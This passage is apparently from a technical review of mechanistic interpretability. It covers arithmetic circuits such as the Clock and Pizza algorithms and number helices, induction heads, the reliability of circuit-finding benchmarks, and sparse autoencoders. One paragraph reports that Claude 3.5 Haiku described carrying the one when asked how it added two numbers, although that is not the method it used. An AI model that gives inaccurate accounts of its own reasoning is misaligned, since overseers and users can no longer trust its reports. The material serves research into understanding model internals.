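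Both networks have circles, so Zhong and colleagues needed predictions that differed between the two algorithms to tell which one a network used. In the Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock algorithm, the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. When they isolated one circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs. The Clock formula explained 75%, which anyone who had tested only that formula could have mistaken for reasonable evidence that the network used the Clock algorithm.

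McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a more general procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, 7 + 8 leaves remainders of 0 and 3. The first remainder narrows the answer to 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the second to 3, 7 or 11, so the answer modulo 12 is 3. Each frequency in a trained network narrows down the answer similarly but less sharply, by favouring numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of the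 modulus.

Other toy networks also compute with a few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network adds this way, and that interventions on its weights confirm that it depends on those frequencies. An earlier study found that multiplication used all frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the study listing the numbers in their ordinary order. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If we order the numbers by their exponents instead, multiplication becomes addition, and a few frequencies are enough.

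### Number helices in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three open-weight models use circles to represent numbers, although ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and so doesn't obviously require them. The models were GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They represented each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the line gives the overall size.

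To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the model's vector for that number with the helix's prediction for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They also tried several alternatives to the helix.

| What they inserted | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the right number | 8.34 |
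| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The vector's main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the helix being flexible enough to fit anything. But the helix did worse than the main directions of variation on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. GPT-J's representations of numbers must therefore have structure that the helix misses.

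Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only 1% of the neurons and replaced the rest with averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the sums. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with values predicted from the helices preserved about three quarters of that performance.

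However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and only suggest that it uses the trigonometric identities. The Pizza algorithm also starts with circles for the two inputs and ends with one for the sum, so most of this evidence would fit either algorithm. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. It is safer to say that these models turn circles for the inputs into circles for the sum, by a method nobody has yet identified.

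The circles themselves appear to be widespread. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic number representations in every type of language model it examines. But only some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser lead a model to represent numbers so that a linear readout can separate them. Two models can therefore share the periodic pattern but differ in how easily their later layers can use it.

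### What month is eight months after July?

Language models also arrange months and weekdays in circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by first computing an ordinary sum. Asked which month comes eight months after July, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, using the same circles it uses for plain arithmetic, whose periods include 2, 5 and 10. It turns 15 into March only in later layers. The model therefore doesn't use a Clock of period 12, which would go straight from 7 and 8 to 3.

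The computation happens largely in layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues swapped in a different starting month just before that layer's MLP, the model gave the matching answer more than 95% of the time. Making the swap just after the MLP lowered the success rate by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had already combined the month with the number of months to add. They found no circle of months for the answer there, and one appeared only around layers 22 to 25.

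They also moved the internal sum between prompts and removed neurons from layer 18.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Move the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months | The model answers "February", and such transfers succeed about as often as it normally gets months right |
| Move the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem | The model answers 14, or sometimes 114; such transfers succeed over 60% of the time and never produce a month |
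| Remove 28 neurons | Accuracy on addition falls from 95% to 24% |
| Remove all the other neurons in the layer | Accuracy on addition falls from 95% to 86% |

The clearest evidence against a 12-month Clock comes from taking sums from month questions and inserting them into an addition problem. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers in the addition problem. A Clock with period 12 would have made the two sums identical before they were moved.

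The model's mistakes also suggest that it first adds and then converts the sum to a month. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger. A 12-month Clock should be no less accurate when the sum passes December. For the questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", moving the sum into an addition problem still revealed the correct number (here 30) in 63% of cases, so in those cases only the conversion had failed.

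The 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, fall into groups by period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing those two made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity. The model uses the same groups for plain addition, months, weekdays and hours. The MLP that Csordás and colleagues trained on two separate sums learned a separate adder for each, so the language model reuses its parts more here than the toy network did. Calling the neurons a module would also require showing that removing them leaves unrelated abilities intact.

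Steering gave more qualified support. Feucht and colleagues located the circles using plain addition, then changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours by adjusting its position on those circles. They had to amplify the signal tenfold, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the later computation. They studied only one model and didn't determine how it turns a sum of 15 into March.

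### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B fires because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others may fire because the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the score of 158.

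In Llama3-8B, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when all other components' activity was replaced with averages. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for high faithfulness, and 91% of these neurons could be matched to a rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training, with nothing like the toy transformer's switch from memorising to a general method.

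These rules and the circles can describe the same neuron. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that fires when the first number is even a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it responds with period 2. When Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, one of the 28 neurons multiplies two signals. One signal is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore works like an entry in a small addition table, but its output lies on the circle of period 5.

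Even a toy network with a known algorithm could look like a bag of heuristics. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the first-layer neurons each follow one frequency, they fire only for a limited set of nearby answers on their circle. Individually, these neurons are also simple rules that favour some answers. A list of rules therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that connects them. To find out whether there is one, researchers would have to test whether the neurons for each period cover all the cases evenly and whether their outputs add up to the right angle.

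The accounts differ on how orderly the neurons are. Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons don't fire on problems their rule covers. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but together the neurons supported the right answer slightly less. The neurons could be implementing a collection of unreliable rules or a noisy version of a general algorithm. The heuristic account also covers more of arithmetic, including operations where the helix fits poorly. For addition, the two accounts seem to describe the same computation at different levels, but it isn't clear that this holds for multiplication and division.

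*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses attribution graphs, which trace how the features of a substitute model contribute to an answer. For 36 + 59, the graphs show two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and the other has effectively memorised that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the method it had used.

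Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit path on a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year. For this journal, the year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995, and the feature for adding the last digits, 6 + 9, was active. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This supports the idea that the model uses its addition table outside plain arithmetic. But the addition results come from selected examples, and Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

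The two paths resemble the helix, which has a line for overall size and a circle of period 10 for the last digit. They also narrow down the answer much as the approximate remainder theorem does. The main difference is that Claude's last digit seems to come from a table rather than a rotation. The method may be partly responsible for this difference, since a substitute model that describes everything with a few active features could break a smooth rotation into separate table entries.

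### Induction heads

The induction circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in a text, also comes from toy networks. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2021 in two-layer transformers with attention but no MLPs. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in larger models and proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the prompt (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*).

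Attention heads that match and copy, called induction heads, do exist in larger models, but it is harder to show that they account for most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had strong evidence from interventions in small attention-only models, but mostly correlations in larger models with MLPs. Later papers often leave out this distinction. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, cite the work as finding that induction heads primarily drive in-context learning. Trott found that the previous-token heads, which form the first half of the circuit, don't have a fixed position.

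Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, combined induction heads with modular addition by training a toy two-layer transformer on problems such as "*b* = 17, *a* = 42, *b* + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. In the first layer, each number attends to the variable before it. In the second, the final token attends to the number whose variable matches the one in the sum. This is an induction head that passes the number to an MLP instead of copying it to the output. The MLP then adds using the familiar frequencies, whether the problem gives the numbers directly or through variables.

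The adding part got 99.94% of sums right when run by itself. The whole network reached 99.6% accuracy on problems with variables in positions where it had never seen them during training. Exoo and colleagues analysed only one training run in detail. If language models work the same way, one adder should serve both stated and looked-up numbers. Llama's 28 neurons fit that prediction, since they serve both numerals and month names. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines the same question for heuristic neurons by comparing plain sums, word problems and code.

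### What transferred

The representation of numbers transferred best. Researchers predicted periodic number features from toy networks, found them in several language models, and showed through interventions that the models use them. The general strategy of combining several periods to narrow down an answer probably transferred too. There is much less evidence for the exact Clock algorithm, because nobody has isolated its central step in a language model. For calendar months, the toy result suggested a specific algorithm that turned out to be wrong, but it still helped Feucht and colleagues decide which circles to look for and what would count as evidence against the guess.

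Explanations of the language models do not meet the high standard of proof reached in the toy network. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything their explanation left out, the toy network improved. In the language models, even the best substitutes lose something. For example, the helix fails to recover 14% of the effect, and accuracy falls by nine points when only the 28 neurons remain in their layer.

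Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case. Researchers can run every pair of numbers below 100 through a model, they know every correct answer, and they can guess the likely periods from the decimal system. For a behaviour such as deception, they have no comparable list of inputs and no toy network whose algorithm they could expect to find in a large model.

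## Do circuit-finding methods tested on known circuits work on language models?

Researchers worked out the modular-addition algorithms largely by hand. Automatic methods are meant to replace much of that work by searching a model for the circuit behind a given behaviour. Developers can test these methods on small networks built to contain a known circuit. They then run the same methods on pretrained language models, where nobody knows the correct circuit.

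### Activation patching and its shortcut

Much of this research uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Activation patching* tests whether a component matters to it in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record a score. This is usually the logit difference, or how much higher the model rates "Mary" than a competing answer.
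2. Run the model on a counterfactual prompt with a different answer, and save each component's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the score moves.

Researchers can also patch an *edge*, a connection between two components, by replacing only what the first component passes to the second. This takes a separate run for every edge, and GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of them. *Attribution patching* instead estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients:

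estimated effect = (counterfactual activation − original activation) × gradient of the score

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly, so the formula assumes that this rate stays the same between the original activation and the counterfactual one. Suppose the score rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, patching lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

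A variant that uses *integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. At 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 1 at two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives an estimated drop of 1.2, much closer to the true drop of 1.

Even exact patching can miss redundant edges. If either of two edges is enough for the task, the behaviour breaks only when both are patched.

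### Scoring a circuit

Once a method has ranked the edges, researchers keep the top ones, patch all the others and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

(score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of full model − score of empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every edge patched. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 2.6, then faithfulness is (2.6 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.9. A circuit that scores 4 has a faithfulness of 1.25, which can happen when it leaves out components that lower the score for the right answer. A value above 1 means that the circuit does the task better than the model but explains the model less well.

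### Building networks with known circuits

A tool called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows exactly which components carry out each step. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that the resulting networks are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no features in superposition.

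Gupta and colleagues therefore used each Tracr network as a template for training a more natural one. They chose which attention heads and MLPs in the new network would carry out each step of the Tracr program. During training, they ran the network on one input while replacing one component's activation with its activation on another input. The network's output had to change exactly as the program's would after the same swap, or stay the same if the component had no role in the program.

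The second rule prevents unassigned components from contributing to the output. Without it, a network could compute 3*x* + 2 in the right component while two others added *x* and −*x*, which cancel out in normal use. The 16 main networks passed both tests on all validation data and had weight distributions much like those of ordinary trained networks.

These networks are still unusual in other ways. Each performs one small task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Their gradients were also very small, possibly because of the strict training, and this may put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the intended circuit did affect the output. They note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, but also that the known circuits may not be entirely accurate.

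Most programs may be hard to implant this way. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to add 30 networks to the benchmark using the same training procedure. Only eight were usable, because 21 networks didn't reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs and one program took too long to compile. The original benchmark already included 59 programs from the same collection, so the remaining ones may have been harder than average. Even so, a benchmark built like this contains only circuits that the procedure can implant, which may also be easier to find.

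The benchmark is also less varied than its 86 networks suggest. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 of them because they had the same circuits as eight others.

### Recovering the known circuits

Tan and colleagues reran several standard methods on 16 networks. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. Subnetwork probing trains a mask, much as Csordás and colleagues did. The table gives the median AUROC, which is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. The last two columns show results when each method is limited to a circuit no larger than the true one.

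| Method | AUROC | Share of chosen edges that are correct | Share of true edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| Attribution patching | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |

The chosen circuits contain many errors despite high AUROC values because true edges are rare. A typical network in this test has 262 edges, and a typical circuit contains 5.7% of them, or about 15. At an AUROC of 0.975, the average true edge ranks below 2.5% of the 247 edges outside the circuit, or about six. A researcher who picks the top 15 edges could easily include several wrong ones.

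The known circuits also let researchers check whether faithful circuits are correct, and often they aren't. Of the five standard methods that Tan and colleagues reran, a version of subnetwork probing that masks whole components was the worst at identifying the right edges, with an average precision of 0.35 against 0.49 for attribution patching. But its circuits reproduced the networks' behaviour better than attribution patching's did, so a researcher with only the faithfulness scores would have preferred the less accurate method.

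Tan and colleagues also trained a neural network to recognise circuits, using examples where the true circuit was known. It reached an AUROC of 0.946 on networks it hadn't seen, but found only 46% of the true edges when it was limited to choosing as many edges as the true circuit has. They haven't yet tested it on pretrained language models, which have no known circuits to train on.

### What happens on pretrained models

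Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on four open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averaged its distance from 1, so the best score is zero. They also ran the methods on one network with a known IOI circuit, which allows a direct comparison.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Distance, Llama-3.1 8B |
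|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The same, with gradients averaged along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Attribution patching worked far better than chance on every model, including the largest. But results on the known circuit poorly predicted which methods would work on language models. Information flow routes, a method that compares components' outputs and inputs without any patching, tied with one of the best methods on the known circuit but did worse than random edges on Llama. Exact patching did worse than random edges on the known circuit but was the best method on GPT-2 small.

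Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst case, and claim that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. The results above count against this claim, because exact patching failed on a network of the kind in the benchmark but succeeded on GPT-2 small. However, one network is a small sample, GPT-2 small is an old model, and exact patching may have done worse because Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer prompts to save time.

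A good distance score also doesn't guarantee that a method can find a faithful circuit small enough for anyone to understand, because large circuits dominate the average. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of zero at every size up to 2% of the edges, and a perfect 1 from 5% upwards. Its distance would be only about 0.03, similar to the best results for GPT-2 small.

Results were worse on harder tasks. The best distance for Llama (lower is better) was 0.18 on difficult school science questions, compared with 0.01 on IOI. In a 2025 shared task based on the benchmark, Mondorf and colleagues explored combining several circuit-finding methods.

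A second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate an intermediate quantity in a model. One hypothesis was that models add by carrying the one. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If a model stores whether there is a carry, copying that stored value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best attempt produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases on Llama and 44% on Gemma-2 2B. This fits the evidence that language models add with circles and lookup tables instead of carrying the one, although the methods may also have missed a carry that exists. The methods did better at locating the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, succeeding more than 80% of the time. Sparse-autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for this purpose.

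### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that do the same task. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit got every answer right with all other edges set to zero, yet the two shared only 96 edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

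The pattern held across common test tasks, and more searches didn't converge on a shared core. Twenty IOI circuits shared only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of them. Existing methods were also unstable. ACDC found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it examined the attention heads in a layer, and attribution patching found different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

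It is less clear whether GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. Removing the first circuit left about 93% of the second one's edges in place, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy still fell to 46%, slightly below guessing. The second circuit does the task on its own but not with the rest of the remaining model, so it isn't a backup that keeps the model working. The search favored circuits that do the task alone and whose removal breaks it, so it selected for this combination. An untrained network would be a useful control here, as it was for Lepori and colleagues' masks.

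Chen and colleagues also report that the two circuits overlap much more in their components than in their connections, though they did not design the search to keep the number of components small.

Their most extreme circuit has three edges, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. It got 86.7% of IOI prompts right. But none of these edges feeds the parts of the head that determine which words it attends to, so the head may attend to all the words equally and suppress each name according to how often it appears. This would favour "Mary", since "John" appears twice. If so, the circuit solves the task with a shortcut created by zeroing the other edges, and the full model may do something else.

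Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is essential. Searches that excluded all three failed on the full task, but succeeded when the researchers separated prompts that mention Mary first from those that mention John first. However, separating the prompts makes the task much easier, because if the answer is always the first name, a circuit can copy that name without identifying who is giving the apple.

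The results therefore depend heavily on the standard of success. In these experiments, a circuit only had to rate the right name above the wrong one. When a method called Edge Pruning had to meet a stricter standard, matching the full model's predictions for every possible next token, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34% (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). The overlap was 6% when the method only had to get the task right.

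### The same task in different prompts

A circuit can also fail when the prompts change. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of four tasks, found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a transfer as failed if faithfulness dropped by more than sampling noise could explain.

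| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the box task, Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen for questions about the first object. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The circuits for repeated sequences, the task usually associated with induction heads, always transferred.

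These versions differed in more than wording, since some involved three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. Many of the one-way failures could mean that one version needs everything the other needs, plus something more. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of separate mechanisms.

Conversely, one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with box prompts and searched for a single circuit in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits and 70% appeared in just one. A high score on a mixed dataset therefore doesn't show that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai and colleagues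 suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each prompt before looking for circuits.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a similar dependence on sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Anyone adjusting a circuit to control a behaviour would therefore have to test many phrasings.

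### When the denominator is close to zero

Faithfulness can also vary widely between prompts with the same template, even when each prompt has its own circuit. Wu and colleagues traced the most extreme values largely to the formula's denominator, which measures how much the full model's score changes between the counterfactual and original prompts. When that score barely changes, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a modest error into a very large one.

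Here are two invented prompts on which the circuit is wrong by the same amount:

| | Change in full model's score | Change in circuit's score | Error | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 21 |

Averaging the two faithfulness values gives 10.9, which looks very poor, while adding up the changes first gives 0.81/0.81 = 1, which looks perfect. Neither figure shows that the circuit is off by 0.20 on both prompts, so researchers should also report the unnormalised error. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this error tended to be smaller on the prompts with tiny denominators, although those prompts often had the worst faithfulness.

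The formula doesn't explain everything. On prompts where the model responded weakly, the edges left out of the circuit also accounted for a larger share of the total importance. The formula also can't explain why different templates produce different circuits.

Some instability comes from the methods and can be reduced. Attribution patching can find a different circuit when it is given new prompts from the same source. Wu and colleagues weighted the gradient at each step by how much the activation changes at that step, and the results were either more stable or as stable as before.

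### Is entanglement to blame?

A network can have many valid circuits for one task without sharing any components between tasks, so finding many circuits in a language model doesn't show that it is entangled. Suppose three components each add 1 to the score of the right answer and do nothing else. Each one alone is a perfect circuit when measured by accuracy, and these three circuits don't overlap. But each has a faithfulness of only 0.33, so the only complete circuit by that measure contains all three.

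This kind of redundancy is closer to what Kumar and colleagues call fracture. Conversely, a task may have exactly one circuit, with every component also serving other tasks.

Small networks have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that even small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks have many valid circuits. In Tan and colleagues' tests, where each network performs only one task, circuits could also reproduce the behaviour without containing the right edges. So part of the problem must be the criteria the methods use for what counts as a circuit.

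Chen and colleagues link their mathematical argument to superposition, but it relies on components' effects adding up and doesn't require tasks to share anything. It is also weaker evidence than the experiments, for two reasons. First, the argument weakens quickly as prompts are added. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 edges from 50, so if the total effect on one prompt can take only 2,001 distinguishable values, at least 5 million of these choices must have the same effect. With more prompts, the choices must match on all of them, and by four prompts the possible combinations of effects outnumber the choices of edges. Second, two circuits with the same effect could both be wrong, so the proof has to assume separately that they stay close to the full model.

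Entanglement could still make these methods less reliable in language models. Wu and colleagues tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that different templates would share a circuit. The overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but the overlap between different tasks rose too, and for one task the two increases were similar. The greater overlap between templates could mean that they share a single algorithm, or that the model reuses the same few parts for everything.

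Circuit searches usually can't distinguish these because they measure performance only on the given task, so answering the question still requires a double-dissociation test.

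## Do sparse autoencoders find real features or only planted ones?

Circuit searches need a list of parts, and neurons may be a poor choice if a model stores its features in superposition. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find better parts. SAEs first worked on artificial data built from known features. Researchers have since trained them on production models, where nobody has a list of the features to check the results against.

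### How an SAE separates features

An SAE takes a list of activations, x, from one place in a model and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

reconstruction = W_dec f

The list f has one number for each entry in a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has dimensions. Each entry has a direction of length 1, stored as a column of W_dec. The reconstruction adds up these directions, each multiplied by its entry's number in f. Training minimises

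‖x − W_dec f‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second pushes most of the numbers in f to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer entries active but increases the errors. Researchers call the average number of active entries L0, and some newer designs set it directly. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries on each input, and BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs.

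The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows why the penalty helps. Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. Its two neighbours, each active at strength 1.62, would produce the same arrow. The penalty is 1 for the first explanation and 3.24 for the second, so training favours the right one. But when features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, feature 2 alone would produce the same arrow at strength 0.62. The penalty is then 0.62 for the wrong explanation and 2 for the right one, so training favours the wrong one. The method therefore works only if such features are rarely active together.

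Sparse autoencoders are designed for features that are directions, with few active at once, and they work best when the features are roughly independent. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. Representing them with two separate dictionary entries gives a sparsity penalty of 2, while using a single entry that points halfway between them gives 1.41. If the two features often appear together, this difference pushes training toward merging them.

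### From planted features to Claude

Sharkey, Millidge and Braun showed early on that an SAE could recover planted features from simulated data. According to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which repeated the experiment, the method worked on simulated data but struggled on real models. In *A Small Update to the Sparse Coding Interim Research Report*, which used a tiny language model with 64 neurons in the layer studied, the results looked much more like those from simulated data. The update very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label, including one that responded to the full stop after "Mr".

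Bricken and colleagues then applied SAEs to their one-layer language model. They describe toy models with known features as crucial to their early progress, but for the language model they relied on other evidence. The rater who gave the model's neurons a median score of 0 out of 14 gave the SAE's features a median of 12. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they forced the feature to stay on, the model wrote Arabic characters. An SAE trained on a second model with different starting weights had a feature whose activity closely matched this one's (a correlation of 0.91).

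There is good evidence that such features affect the model's output, because the SAE isn't trained on that output. It is much harder to tell whether the dictionary is complete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from their main dictionary of 4,096 entries, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from the layer. A dictionary of 131,072 entries raised this to 94.5%. But larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones, so the number of features depended on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of "true features" lies behind these versions, but they couldn't check this.

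In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved to a production model, training SAEs with up to 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were abstract. One fired on several kinds of programming error in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When the researchers forced this feature to a high value on correct code, Claude produced an error message. With a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the error.

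These experiments test one feature at a time. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for judging the dictionary as a whole, and that their training objective was only a proxy for interpretability. In a rough test of completeness, they found features for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude could name all of them. Combinations of other features might still represent the missing boroughs, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

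Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a dedicated feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active entries. Their largest SAE had only about 12 million, since 65% of its entries never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. They think finding every feature with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did. This seriously limits audits, since a dangerous behaviour may depend on a rare concept.

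Networks that play board games fall between these extremes and allow a partial check. Templeton and colleagues cite a report that SAEs found only 9 of 180 expected board-state features in a network trained on Othello.

### Making the planted features harder to find

Early toy datasets often had only a few features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) planted 3,200 independent features in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 dictionary entries and was set to use 20 at a time, so both settings matched the data.

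When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200, and two other designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, also recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as in real text. TopK found 43%, and the other three found 7% to 9%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance.

A sparse autoencoder can explain this much variance with so few of the right features for two reasons. First, common features account for much of the activity. In this dataset, the most common 9% account for about 59% of it. Second, a large dictionary is flexible. Any 20 directions in a 100-dimensional space can capture a fifth of the variance on average, and an encoder that can choose the best 20 out of 3,200 captures much more. So we can't tell what share of Claude's features Templeton and colleagues found from the 65%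 of variance they explained.

This dataset may be harder than a real model. Projecting the activations onto a feature's direction gives a signal of 1, plus noise of about 0.45 from the other active features. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the noise would be only about 0.21. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the information was recoverable at least in that case.

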